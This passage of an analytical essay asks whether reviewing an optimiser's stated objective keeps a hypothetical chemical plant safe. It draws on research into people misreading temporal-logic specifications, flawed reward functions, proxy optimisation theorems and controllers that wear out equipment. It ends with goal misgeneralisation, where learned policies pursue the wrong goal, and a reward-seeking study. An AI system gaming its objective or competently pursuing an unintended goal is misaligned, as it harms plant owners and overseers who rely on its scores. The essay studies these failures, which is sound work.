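In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge such specifications. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. Writing G before "pressure ≤ 18", with an interval from 0 to 30 minutes, means that the pressure must stay at or below 18 bar for the whole half hour. Writing F instead means that the pressure must be at or below 18 bar at least once during that half hour.

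Participants saw a grid on which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and carry it home while avoiding red opponents, which never moved. They also saw a specification that restricted the robot's movements. The robot might take any route the specification allowed, so the specification was sound only if all of those routes won the game. Participants had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every route it allows wins.
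- The specification is invalid, because no route can satisfy it.
- The specification is invalid, because it allows at least one route that loses.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

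Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning route. An engineer could make the same mistake with the invented plant. Its limits look sensible to anyone picturing a steady day, but they allow the optimiser to heat the reactor from 160 to 190 °C in a single step. The only deterrent is the weight *w*, which sets the charge for that jump at 18,000 euros. If someone typed 0.2 instead of 20, the charge would be 180 euros, and the objective would look just as reasonable on a steady day.

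Participants were only slightly less confident when they were wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with these methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The plant's objective is also given in words and as a formula, and an engineer may find the words clearer without being any better at predicting what the optimiser will do.

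### From a grid to a plant

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real operations. Their participants were new to the task, had little at stake and did not know how often such specifications were flawed. The process engineer in the hypothetical plant knows the reactor, has ten minutes for each item and can ask colleagues. But the study's grid had fixed rules and stationary opponents, while a plant has worn parts and changing feed.

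The task also differs, because a reviewer of a specification has to consider every route it permits, while an engineer reviewing an objective has to predict only the action that scores best, since the optimiser will pick it. That prediction requires knowing what the plant model will calculate, and nobody can tell by reading the objective that the optimiser will settle at 17.8 bar. The 45 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how well engineers would do, but it is a good reason to test them before relying on their approval.

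In a follow-up with the same short title, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 55 people. This time participants had only two possible answers, valid and invalid, and their accuracy was 65 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so at least part of the improvement probably came from dropping the third answer.

The follow-up also tested whether drawing example routes would help. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, software also checked that each route obeyed the specification. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 66 and 67 per cent in these groups and 62 per cent in the group that drew nothing. Hurley and colleagues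 think that drawing routes may have led people to consider only some of the possibilities.

One participant imagined that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught. Reviewers of an objective could similarly ask how an optimiser could do the most damage while obeying every limit. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for edge cases in which behaviour meets the requirements but defeats their purpose, and using software to find such cases automatically. They did not test either idea.

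### Misreading "until" and "always"

Even experts misread formal rules. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related notation for describing the order of events. Two of them had heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the notation at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience had noticed.

Over two years they questioned students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation before. When translating formulas into English, the researchers got 15 per cent of their answers wrong and the students got 23 to 24 per cent wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 28 per cent for the researchers and 47 per cent for the students.

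One common error was misreading "until". In this logic, "the pressure stays below 16 bar until the second pump restarts" also requires the pump to restart at some point. If it never did, the software would treat the rule as broken even if the pressure stayed below 16 bar. Half of the students in one round missed this kind of requirement.

The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Without it, "if a cooling pump stops, call the operator" applies only to the first moment. If both pumps are running when the optimiser starts, the rule is permanently satisfied, and a pump failure an hour later does not trigger a call.

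People who write a specification may also notice that it is wrong without being able to fix it. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants reported that the rules they had written did not capture what they meant. Rules that software inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable. Interactive tools can also help people write rules correctly. Users of the modelling tool in *PAT-Agent* (2025) got 99.6 per cent of their formal assertions right, significantly more than a control group. But an engineer can write a rule exactly as intended and still not foresee its effects.

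### Eight checks

An engineer can learn more about an objective by calculating what it rewards than by rereading it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for reward functions, the formulas that score behaviour in reinforcement learning. They note that the checks also apply to cost functions in planning and control. An objective that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

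| Check | What to look for | Example in the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The objective rewards a way of working instead of a result | A bonus for staying near 175 °C |
| Preference order | It ranks two courses of events differently from people | A week with emergency releases scores above a quiet week |
| Indifference point | It accepts more risk than people would | One release every 50 hours is worth the gain |
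| Learnable loophole | It pays for bad behaviour that shows up in use | The temperature creeps up and down all day in cheap one-degree steps |
| Missing attribute | It leaves out something that matters | Fan noise |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same harm | A separate charge for reactor wear on top of *w* |
| Trial-and-error design | Someone adjusted the numbers until the results looked right | An engineer lowers *w* until throughput meets the target |
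| Incomplete description | Part of the problem is unstated | The document omits the two-hour horizon |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher score.

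They then calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine functions scored driving below staying parked. Even the strictest function still scored driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they would expect from a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

These results are evidence about how well experts can foresee what an objective will do. Specialists wrote the functions and published them in respected venues, even though a simple calculation would have exposed the problem. They had probably relied on watching what their cars did. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. An objective tuned this way may work in the conditions its designers tested and fail elsewhere.

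One objection is that a severe penalty for crashing can teach a car never to move, because it crashes often early in training. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty as a temporary training aid and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The objection does not apply to the plant's explicit solver, which does not learn by trial and error.

### The price of a pressure release

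The same method works for the invented plant. Suppose its engineers replaced the 18-bar limit with a penalty of 100,000 euros for each emergency pressure release, in which the protective system vents the reactor at 20 bar. Running at 17.8 bar instead of 15 earns an extra 2,000 euros an hour, or 336,000 euros a week, so the plant would still be 36,000 euros ahead after three releases. The objective therefore ranks a week with three emergency releases above a week at 15 bar with none, and few people would agree with that ranking.

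To find the indifference point, the engineer compares a safe hour at 15 bar, which earns 10,000 euros, with a risky hour at 17.8 bar, which earns 12,000. If *q* is the chance of a release in the risky hour, the two are worth the same when

$$10{,}000=(1-q)\times 12{,}000+q\times(12{,}000-100{,}000)$$

This gives *q* = 0.02, so the optimiser will accept up to one release every 50 hours. To find the penalty that matches a risk the company would accept, the engineer can turn the calculation round:

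$$\text{penalty}=\text{extra gain per hour}\times\text{hours per tolerated release}$$

If the company would tolerate only one release in 80,000 hours, or about nine years of continuous running, the penalty has to be 160 million euros.

The calculation assumes that the plant earns the extra 2,000 euros whether or not there is a release, and keeps running afterwards. Suppose instead that each release stops the plant for a day. The plant would have earned 240,000 euros that day at 15 bar, so a release costs 340,000 euros, and the break-even point is one release in 170 hours. But the optimiser's calculation covers only the next two hours, so it would include at most 20,000 euros of the lost earnings and accept one release in 60 hours. An engineer who forgot this two-hour horizon would expect the optimiser to accept only one release in 170 hours, about a third of the actual rate.

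The pressure limit may work better than a penalty of 160 million euros, because with such a large penalty the optimiser's choice depends on its estimate of a very small probability. If it underestimates the hourly risk of a release by one in 100,000, it underestimates the expected cost by 1,600 euros an hour, which is most of the gain. The plant's records could hardly be used to correct the estimate, since even nine years without a release would be compatible with a true rate of one in 27,000 hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

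With a limit, the optimiser has to predict only the pressure, which the plant measures continuously. Engineers still have to judge how often a reactor held at 18 bar will reach 20, but they can do this in advance, add a margin and record their reasons.

Penalties suit harms that the company is willing to trade for money. With *w* at 20, a ten-degree jump costs 2,000 euros, as much as the higher pressure earns in an hour. The engineer can ask the maintenance crew whether a jump does that much damage. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers can add them up without inventing weights. They point out that even risks to life have official prices. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

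### Trying an objective out

With an explicit solver, the engineer can use a copy of the software to replay last week's conditions under the old and new objectives and list the decisions that differ, rather than predict everything by hand. If the engineer lowers *w* from 20 to 5, the list will show the single jumps that replace the two-step moves. A learned policy needs a different test, because changing the written objective does not change the policy until someone retrains it.

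A replay covers only the conditions that occurred. If a dangerous combination of feed, weather and pump wear affects one decision in 10,000, and such decisions are spread at random, a week's replay has an 18 per cent chance of including one. A year's replay would almost certainly include several, but they would be hard to find among more than 100,000 decisions. The engineer is more likely to find one by having the software search for conditions that bring the pressure closest to its limit or make the two objectives differ most.

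Reviewers also have to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated methods for writing reward functions. Two of its authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings matched the benchmark scores well for simple tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, just as a chart of temperature and pressure does not show the strain on a gasket. A plant simulation would have to calculate and display that strain.

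Letting reviewers ask for particular examples helps. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool that finds video clips of an agent behaving in a way the user describes. People with no training in logic wrote formal queries and understood the results, though many needed some practice. With a similar tool, the plant's engineer could ask for every case in which the pressure passed 17.9 bar while throughput was still rising.

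Another aid compares the reviewer's preferences with those of the objective. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some example runs and then check how the reward function ranks them. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and *Q* the number on which they disagree. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions for a small test problem. Seeing the score as well as the functions raised their success rate at picking functions that led to good performance by 41 per cent.

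Suppose the plant's engineer ranks four possible weeks from best to worst: a quiet week at 17.8 bar, a quiet week at 15 bar, a week at 17.8 bar with one release, and a week at 17.8 bar with three. The objective with the 100,000-euro penalty puts the quiet week at 15 bar last, so its ranking matches the engineer's on four of the six pairs, for a score of 0.33. Raising the penalty to a million euros raises the score to a perfect 1, but the optimiser would still accept one release every 500 hours, or about every three weeks. The score does not show this because none of the four weeks tests that rate, so the engineer also needs the indifference point.

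A company can also use the copy of the software to measure how well its reviewers predict what an objective will do. Before each trial, the engineer writes down the pressure and throughput they expect in, say, 20 situations, then compares these predictions with what the software does. Some of the objectives should contain deliberate mistakes, because the people in Siu and colleagues' experiment were worst at spotting specifications that should have failed.

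### Questions that separate rival readings

An instruction can have several reasonable meanings, and the reviewer may have only one of them in mind. "Keep the pressure at or below 18 bar" could apply to every instant or to the average over five minutes. Suppose the pressure is 18.4 bar for one minute and 17.6 for the next four. The average is 17.76 bar, so this run breaks the rule on the first reading and obeys it on the second. The engineer can settle which of the two is intended by saying whether the run is acceptable, without using formal logic. The plant's formula uses a third reading, which checks the pressure only once every five minutes and could miss the peak.

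*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies this approach to software. The system uses a language model to turn an English requirement into several formal versions, discards the poor ones and looks for a concrete case that separates two of the rest. In one example, the requirement was that an item inserted in a list should then appear at the chosen position. Two versions looked equally faithful but differed when the inserted item was empty, a case few people would think of while reading the requirement.

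*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) extends the idea to rules about sequences of events. The software lists every formula up to a certain length that fits the examples a user has labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. It then picks two formulas, finds a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user to label it. Either answer rules out at least one formula, and the software repeats the process until it can no longer distinguish between the remaining formulas.

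In the experiments, this method found a correct formula for all 36 target rules, sometimes from millions of candidates. After an initial ten or so examples, it needed fewer than seven questions on average. If each question took a minute, an engineer could answer that many and still have most of a two-hour Monday review left.

Random examples worked much less well. Roy and Huang also tested a quicker version of their method that sometimes stopped at a wrong formula. In simulated environments such as a taxi service, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected gave the wrong answer in at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of runs. At the invented plant, an error rate of 0.2 per cent would mean about four wrong decisions a week.

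Neither method has yet been properly tested with people. In both sets of experiments, a program that knew the correct rule stood in for the user and never gave a wrong label. A real engineer may be unsure about a borderline run or answer differently on another day. Roy and Huang did test mistaken hints about what kind of rule the user wanted. When the software used these hints to narrow its search, it found the right formula in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs.

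The questions also depend on which formulas the software considers. If one formula applies the pressure limit at every instant and another applies it to an average, the software can generate a question about which is intended. If no formula includes the noise of the cooling fans, it will never generate a question about how that noise affects the neighbours.

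## Do stated objectives leave out what matters?

An engineer can foresee exactly what an objective will do and still approve one that leaves out something important. The argument for reviewing objectives therefore also depends on its second premise, coverage, which is that the declared objective includes what matters.

An optimiser gives no weight to anything its objective omits, such as the noise of the invented plant's cooling fans. If a quiet fan setting cost one euro an hour more in electricity than the loud one, the optimiser would always pick the loud setting, however many households the noise woke. An operator who lived nearby might choose the quiet setting without asking anyone.

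An optimiser can often raise its score by using up something its objective doesn't mention, because the processes in a plant compete for limited energy, time and material strength. An omission can therefore do more harm than if the optimiser simply left the omitted thing alone. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), a refining trade publication, describes an everyday example: running a catalytic reactor harder improves conversion at once but ages the catalyst faster. If the objective counts only today's conversion, the optimiser can age the catalyst without lowering its score.

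### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine an objective that rewards only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score towards the highest available. The results do not depend on the route it takes.

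Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. Suppose a machine that ignores equipment life stopped optimizing while some of that life was left. It could still raise its score by giving up a little more of that life and using the freed resources to increase throughput, so it had not yet reached the maximum.

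That outcome is not necessarily bad, since the gains may be worth more than what the machine gave up. Theorem 2 concerns the cases in which they are not. Choose any level of true value, however low. Optimisation will eventually push the true value down to that level or below it, provided that two conditions hold:

- The states that are both affordable and at least as good as any chosen level form a closed and bounded set. Mathematicians call such a set *compact*. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
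- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If compactness fails, a machine can fully optimize at least one incomplete objective without this unlimited loss. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple case in which two attributes together cannot exceed 5 and the second is worth twice as much as the first. A machine that raises only the second gains more value than it loses with every trade. Similarly, if an extra tonne of product always earned twice what the extra wear cost, the owner would lose nothing by leaving wear out of the objective. Compactness tends to hold where returns diminish, so that each further tonne is worth less than the one before or causes more wear.

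### Throughput, energy and equipment life

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. A smaller version can describe a plant with three attributes, each measured in points: throughput *x*, energy saving *y* and equipment life *z*. They share one limit, and the true value is their sum:

$$x^2+y^2+z^2=100,\qquad V=x+y+z$$

Because the attributes are squared, each additional point of an attribute uses more of the limit than the last. The declared objective is to maximise *x* + *y*. The optimiser starts at *x* = *y* = 4, which leaves 8.2 points of equipment life, and raises *x* and *y* equally.

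| *x* and *y*, each | Equipment life *z* | Stated score *x* + *y* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| 5.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 6.1 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 6.8 | 2.6 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, raising the stated score by another point reduces equipment life by about half a point, which is a worthwhile trade. At the peak it reduces equipment life by a full point, and by the time *z* has fallen to 2.6, it does so by 2.6 points. The optimiser makes all of these trades because equipment life does not affect its score.

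The true value stops falling at 14.1 only because equipment life cannot go below zero. Neth makes this point against Theorem 2, which shows that losses would be huge if omitted attributes could fall far enough, but does not show that they can. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, although an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

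Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The example meets the condition because the plant's true value with no equipment life is at most 14.1, compared with 16.2 at the start. But if the plant had started at *x* = *y* = 1, with 9.9 points of equipment life and a true value of 11.9, wearing the equipment out completely would have been an improvement. Reviewers can therefore ask, for each known omission, whether the plant could lose all of that quantity and still be in a better state than it is now.

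### Why early results mislead

Suppose the optimiser raises its stated score by 0.1 points a week, reaching 14.1 after 61 weeks. A six-month trial would end with the stated score at 10.6 and the true value at 17.2. Even reviewers who could measure equipment life perfectly would correctly conclude that the plant had improved. The true value peaks after about 35 weeks and does not drop below its starting level until week 57. Two thirds of the fall from the peak comes in the last five of the 61 weeks.

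Real reviewers usually know less than this. Operators meter a plant's throughput and energy continuously, but may learn about equipment life only when someone opens the machine for inspection. Until then, the Monday report shows a score that has never gone down. The three-month BCOOLER trials, for example, were long enough to establish a saving but too short to show whether the chillers would wear out a year early, though there is no sign that they will.

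The pace of 0.1 points a week is an assumption, and the theorems don't establish how fast the change would happen. An explicit solver free to move its setpoints might go from 16.2 to 14.1 in a day, before anyone reviews it.

### Holding still or changing the objective

In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for ways to make optimisation beneficial again. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that value and costs change smoothly, and that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before and costs no less.

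One approach is to limit the machine's impact. If it keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and scores the others as people would value them at those fixed levels, any rise in its score is a real gain of the same size. In the three-quantity example, this prevents the loss but also rules out any gain, because with *z* fixed at 8.2 the plant is already at its best. Such a machine is hard to build because it has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

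In the other approach, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as this increases the rewarded ones.

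With an efficient machine, small improvements in the score are real improvements if the objective names the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of the attribute, *U* is true value and *C* measures the use of the shared limit, so sensitivity is the value gained per unit of the limit used. In the example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. At the start this is 0.125 for throughput and energy saving and 0.061 for equipment life, so *x* + *y* is the right objective. When all three attributes reach 5.8, their sensitivities are equal. From then on equipment life has the highest sensitivity, and people should put it in the objective. The guarantee holds only near the state where people chose the objective, so the machine must not move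 too far from that state before the next review.

In theory, combining the two approaches works best. If each new objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

Neth doubts that people could follow this recipe. They would have to measure every attribute and know how much it matters, yet they often leave attributes out because they can't measure them. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall and then looking for a better objective. In the example, the true value stays within 0.05 points of its peak from week 30 to week 41, so nobody would notice the turning point. But stopping a few weeks late would lose very little value, as long as somebody eventually notices the decline.

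### Naming everything at the wrong price

Adding the missing attribute does not always solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that reward every attribute people care about but trade them off differently from how people would. For any state in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, some such objective leads the optimiser there, however little people value that state. In their example, the objective of an AI system that runs a restaurant rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the system still sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove that such objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to write one.

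In the three-quantity example, the plant ends up worse than it started if the objective counts equipment life at less than about 38 per cent of its true weight. At half the true weight, the plant ends at 16.7, slightly better than it started. At a fifth, it ends at 15.4, which is worse than leaving the plant alone.

Something similar happened in simulation at the ETA Research Factory, the testbed in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The objective for its heating network included a penalty for switching units on, and a separate rule made each combined heat and power unit run for at least three hours once started. Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The units' average run fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, or about 3.5 times as many starts per hour of operation. These runs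 met the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but frequent starts wear the units out. In a three-day test on the real network, average runs were nearly as long as under the conventional controller, and costs were slightly higher. The simulation therefore shows that the policy would start the units more often in exchange for lower operating costs, but it is not evidence of damage to the equipment.

Engineers can add the cost of wear to a controller's objective, but this does not ensure that a learned policy will avoid wear. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, note that learned controllers for buildings typically count only energy cost and comfort. For a heat pump, they divided the price of a compressor, about 2,000 euros, by its rated 150,000 starts and added a penalty of 1.33 cents per start to the objective. They then trained two policies with different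 algorithms and tested both on an emulator of a heated building. One policy never stopped the compressor. The other started it about four times as often as the standard controller in the colder of two test periods, and nearly twice as often in the milder one.

Even the better result depends on how "on" is defined. The first policy sometimes ran the compressor at only 0.1 per cent of capacity, which counted as "on", whereas a real variable-speed unit needs at least 10 to 20 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic threshold would be a stricter test. They also did not train a policy without the charge, so their results cannot show how much difference it made.

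Another option is to use a limit set by the manufacturer. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a controller for industrial air compressors that gives each machine an hourly allowance of starts and stops and penalises any excess. This avoids having to estimate what a single start costs, but the controller can still exceed the allowance if it accepts the penalty.

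### A controller that never finished

Reviewers may also overlook a requirement so obvious that nobody writes it down, such as that the machine should do its job. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, came across this problem in a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in a series of passes. A language model wrote short programs that set how much thickness to remove in each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

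Siboni and colleagues then checked 174 of these programs against 11 specifications. They proved three safety properties for every program: it never rolls the slab thinner than ordered, never exceeds the limit for a single pass, and never outputs a negative reduction. Yet the best-scoring program failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range it had been developed on, while a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand failed on only 2.

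In one of the five, the program had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, which was 15 nanometres over the mill's 3.4 mm limit for one pass. The program therefore skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

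A mill that does nothing satisfies all three safety properties. Siboni and colleagues write that one more property would have exposed the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the program must remove at least 1 mm. The objective did encourage progress, because the program lost points for every pass, but none of the eight jobs used to develop the programs revealed the fault. The omission was in the list of properties a reviewer would rely on to approve the program. The invented plant's limits have the same gap, since a reactor that makes almost nothing could stay within all four.

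The objective also treated the mill's force and torque limits as penalties rather than constraints. Over 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded these limits 13 times and the hand-written controller 4 times, although the program had the higher average score (60.9 versus 46.7).

Keeping several programs helped. The researchers chose sets of four that complemented each other and used the simulator to pick the best program for each job. One set failed on a single unfamiliar job, and another completed all 42. A plant could do the same if its simulator were accurate enough to predict a stall.

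### Is there an industrial case?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an autonomous optimiser that met its stated target by wearing out its plant. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies have little reason to publish such a failure and the damage may look like ordinary wear.

The nearest well-documented case concerns people working to targets, not software that chooses its own actions. The US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) investigated injuries at Amazon's warehouses and described an internal study, Project Soteria, of two temporary policies from the COVID-19 pandemic: extra time off, and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed requirements. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury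 and recommended keeping them, but company leaders refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity.

The committee also reports that Amazon's leaders changed the study's purpose from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries. In optimisation terms, they turned injuries from the objective into a constraint, capped at the existing level.

A second internal study estimated how many repetitive movements a worker could make before the risk of lower-back injury rose. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* gives the figure as 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. The committee says Amazon never enforced this limit because of the possible effect on "customer experience". Amazon calls the report's main premise fundamentally flawed and argues that, if it were accurate, injuries would rise with speed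 and productivity.

If the committee is right, Amazon had a figure for the harm and chose not to use it. People who write objectives for machines may be tempted to do the same. In the three-quantity example, a floor of 5 under equipment life raises the final true value by 3.1 points but lowers the stated score by 1.9 points, or 13 per cent. A manager whose bonus depends on the stated score has a reason to leave the floor out, so what an objective covers also depends on who writes it and what they are paid for.

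### What limits and protective systems catch

Supporters of objective review can reply that an objective need not value everything, as long as limits stop the optimiser before it does serious harm. The example gives them considerable support. With a floor of *z* = 5, the optimiser stops at *x* = *y* = 6.1, where the true value is 17.2 and the best possible is 17.3. The engineer does not need to know exactly what equipment life is worth, because any floor between 2.6 and 8.2 leaves the plant better off than at the start.

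Theorem 1 still applies, however, with the floor as the new minimum, so equipment life falls to 5 and stays there. Engineers should therefore set the floor at a level they would accept permanently, which may be well above what they would tolerate for an hour.

The hypothetical plant's protective system would shut it down at 20 bar even if the objective included no pressure limit, and a similar system could do the same for temperature. This works for pressure and temperature because sensors measure them directly, engineers know roughly where the danger begins, and shutting down removes the danger.

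Wear is different because it accumulates while every reading looks normal. At the ETA Research Factory, the conventional controller takes over automatically if the temperature in a storage tank leaves its permitted range, but starting a heat and power unit too often would not trigger that takeover. Engineers can limit a running total, such as starts per week, but they have to know which total to limit.

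Workload rarely appears in a control system. Suppose raising the invented plant's throughput from 20 to 24 tonnes an hour clogs a feed filter every two days instead of every four. The maintenance crew then has to change the filter twice as often, in the heat beside the reactor. Neither the optimiser nor the protective system measures this extra work, though anyone on the crew could tell the engineer about it.

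Pollution often has a legal limit, but emissions can rise a long way without reaching it. Say the plant's permit allows 50 milligrams of solvent vapour per cubic metre of exhaust air, and operators have always kept the level around 30. Cleaning the air takes energy, so the optimiser lets the level rise to 49. If the plant emits 10,000 cubic metres of exhaust an hour all year, it releases about 1.7 tonnes more solvent without breaking its permit. The authority may find that acceptable. But if it chose 50 because it expected plants to stay well below that, as they did under human operators, the limit no longer has the effect the authority intended.

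The optimiser can also move costs outside its objective. Suppose it saves 100 euros an hour on cooling by sending warmer water to the unit next door, which then spends an extra 150 euros an hour on cooling. Both units stay within their limits. The Monday report shows a saving of 16,800 euros a week, while the site as a whole loses 8,400. The loss appears only in the other unit's energy bill, so the process engineer will not find it by rereading the objective or checking the plant's own records.

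## Does the system pursue what was stated?

The third premise of the case for objective review, pursuit, is that the optimiser follows the stated objective. If it doesn't, the objective can fail to control the plant even when it includes everything that matters and weights it all correctly. How safe the premise is depends mostly on the kind of optimiser. An explicit solver applies the objective's formula every five minutes, a learned policy used the formula only in training, and a language-model agent has to interpret the objective's wording.

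### A pressure sensor that reads low

An explicit solver does what its formula requires, but its information about the plant comes only from sensors and a model. The pressure *p* in the invented plant's objective is an instrument reading. Suppose the instrument starts to read low, and the error grows by 0.1 bar each week. The optimiser keeps the reading at 17.8 bar, so the true pressure rises.

| Week | Reading (bar) | True pressure (bar) | Throughput (tonnes an hour) | What happens |
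|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 24.0 | Normal running |
| 2 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 24.3 | The plant reaches its limit |
| 12 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 25.7 | The original gaskets start to leak |
| 22 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 27.1 | The protective system shuts the plant down |

These figures assume that throughput keeps rising with pressure at the rate it did between 15 and 17.8 bar. The alarm at 18 bar uses the same instrument, so it never sounds. Every Monday the engineer sees a steady pressure and about 12,000 euros more income than the week before. Nothing is wrong with the objective or the calculation. Only the protective system, which has its own sensor, stops the actual pressure from rising.

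By week 12 the plant model predicts 19 bar at this throughput, while the sensor shows 17.8. The gap is a clue that the sensor may be reading low, but controllers of this kind commonly treat such a gap as an error in the model and adjust the model to fit the latest reading. That is usually sensible, because a fresh catalyst, for example, might let the reactor make more at the same pressure, but here it removes the clue to the sensor error.

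Errors in the model do more damage where no sensor can correct them. If the laboratory tests purity once a day, a mistake in the purity model can affect 288 decisions before anyone learns of it.

Even so, the explicit solver comes closest to satisfying the premise. Its faults are ordinary engineering problems with standard remedies. For example, at this rate of drift, recalibrating the sensor every two weeks would keep the true pressure at or below 18 bar.

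### A policy that learned something else

Several rules of behaviour can earn a learned policy the same reward in training but lead to different actions in new conditions. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the standard example, in which experimenters in 2022 rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end in training, so the two goals earned the same reward until the experimenters moved the coin. In an earlier case, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

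The 2022 work separated failures of goal from failures of capability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the difference between pursuing the wrong target and pursuing a target badly. Operators are more likely to notice a loss of capability, because a policy that loses its skill in hot weather makes the pressure swing, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal produces smooth readings.

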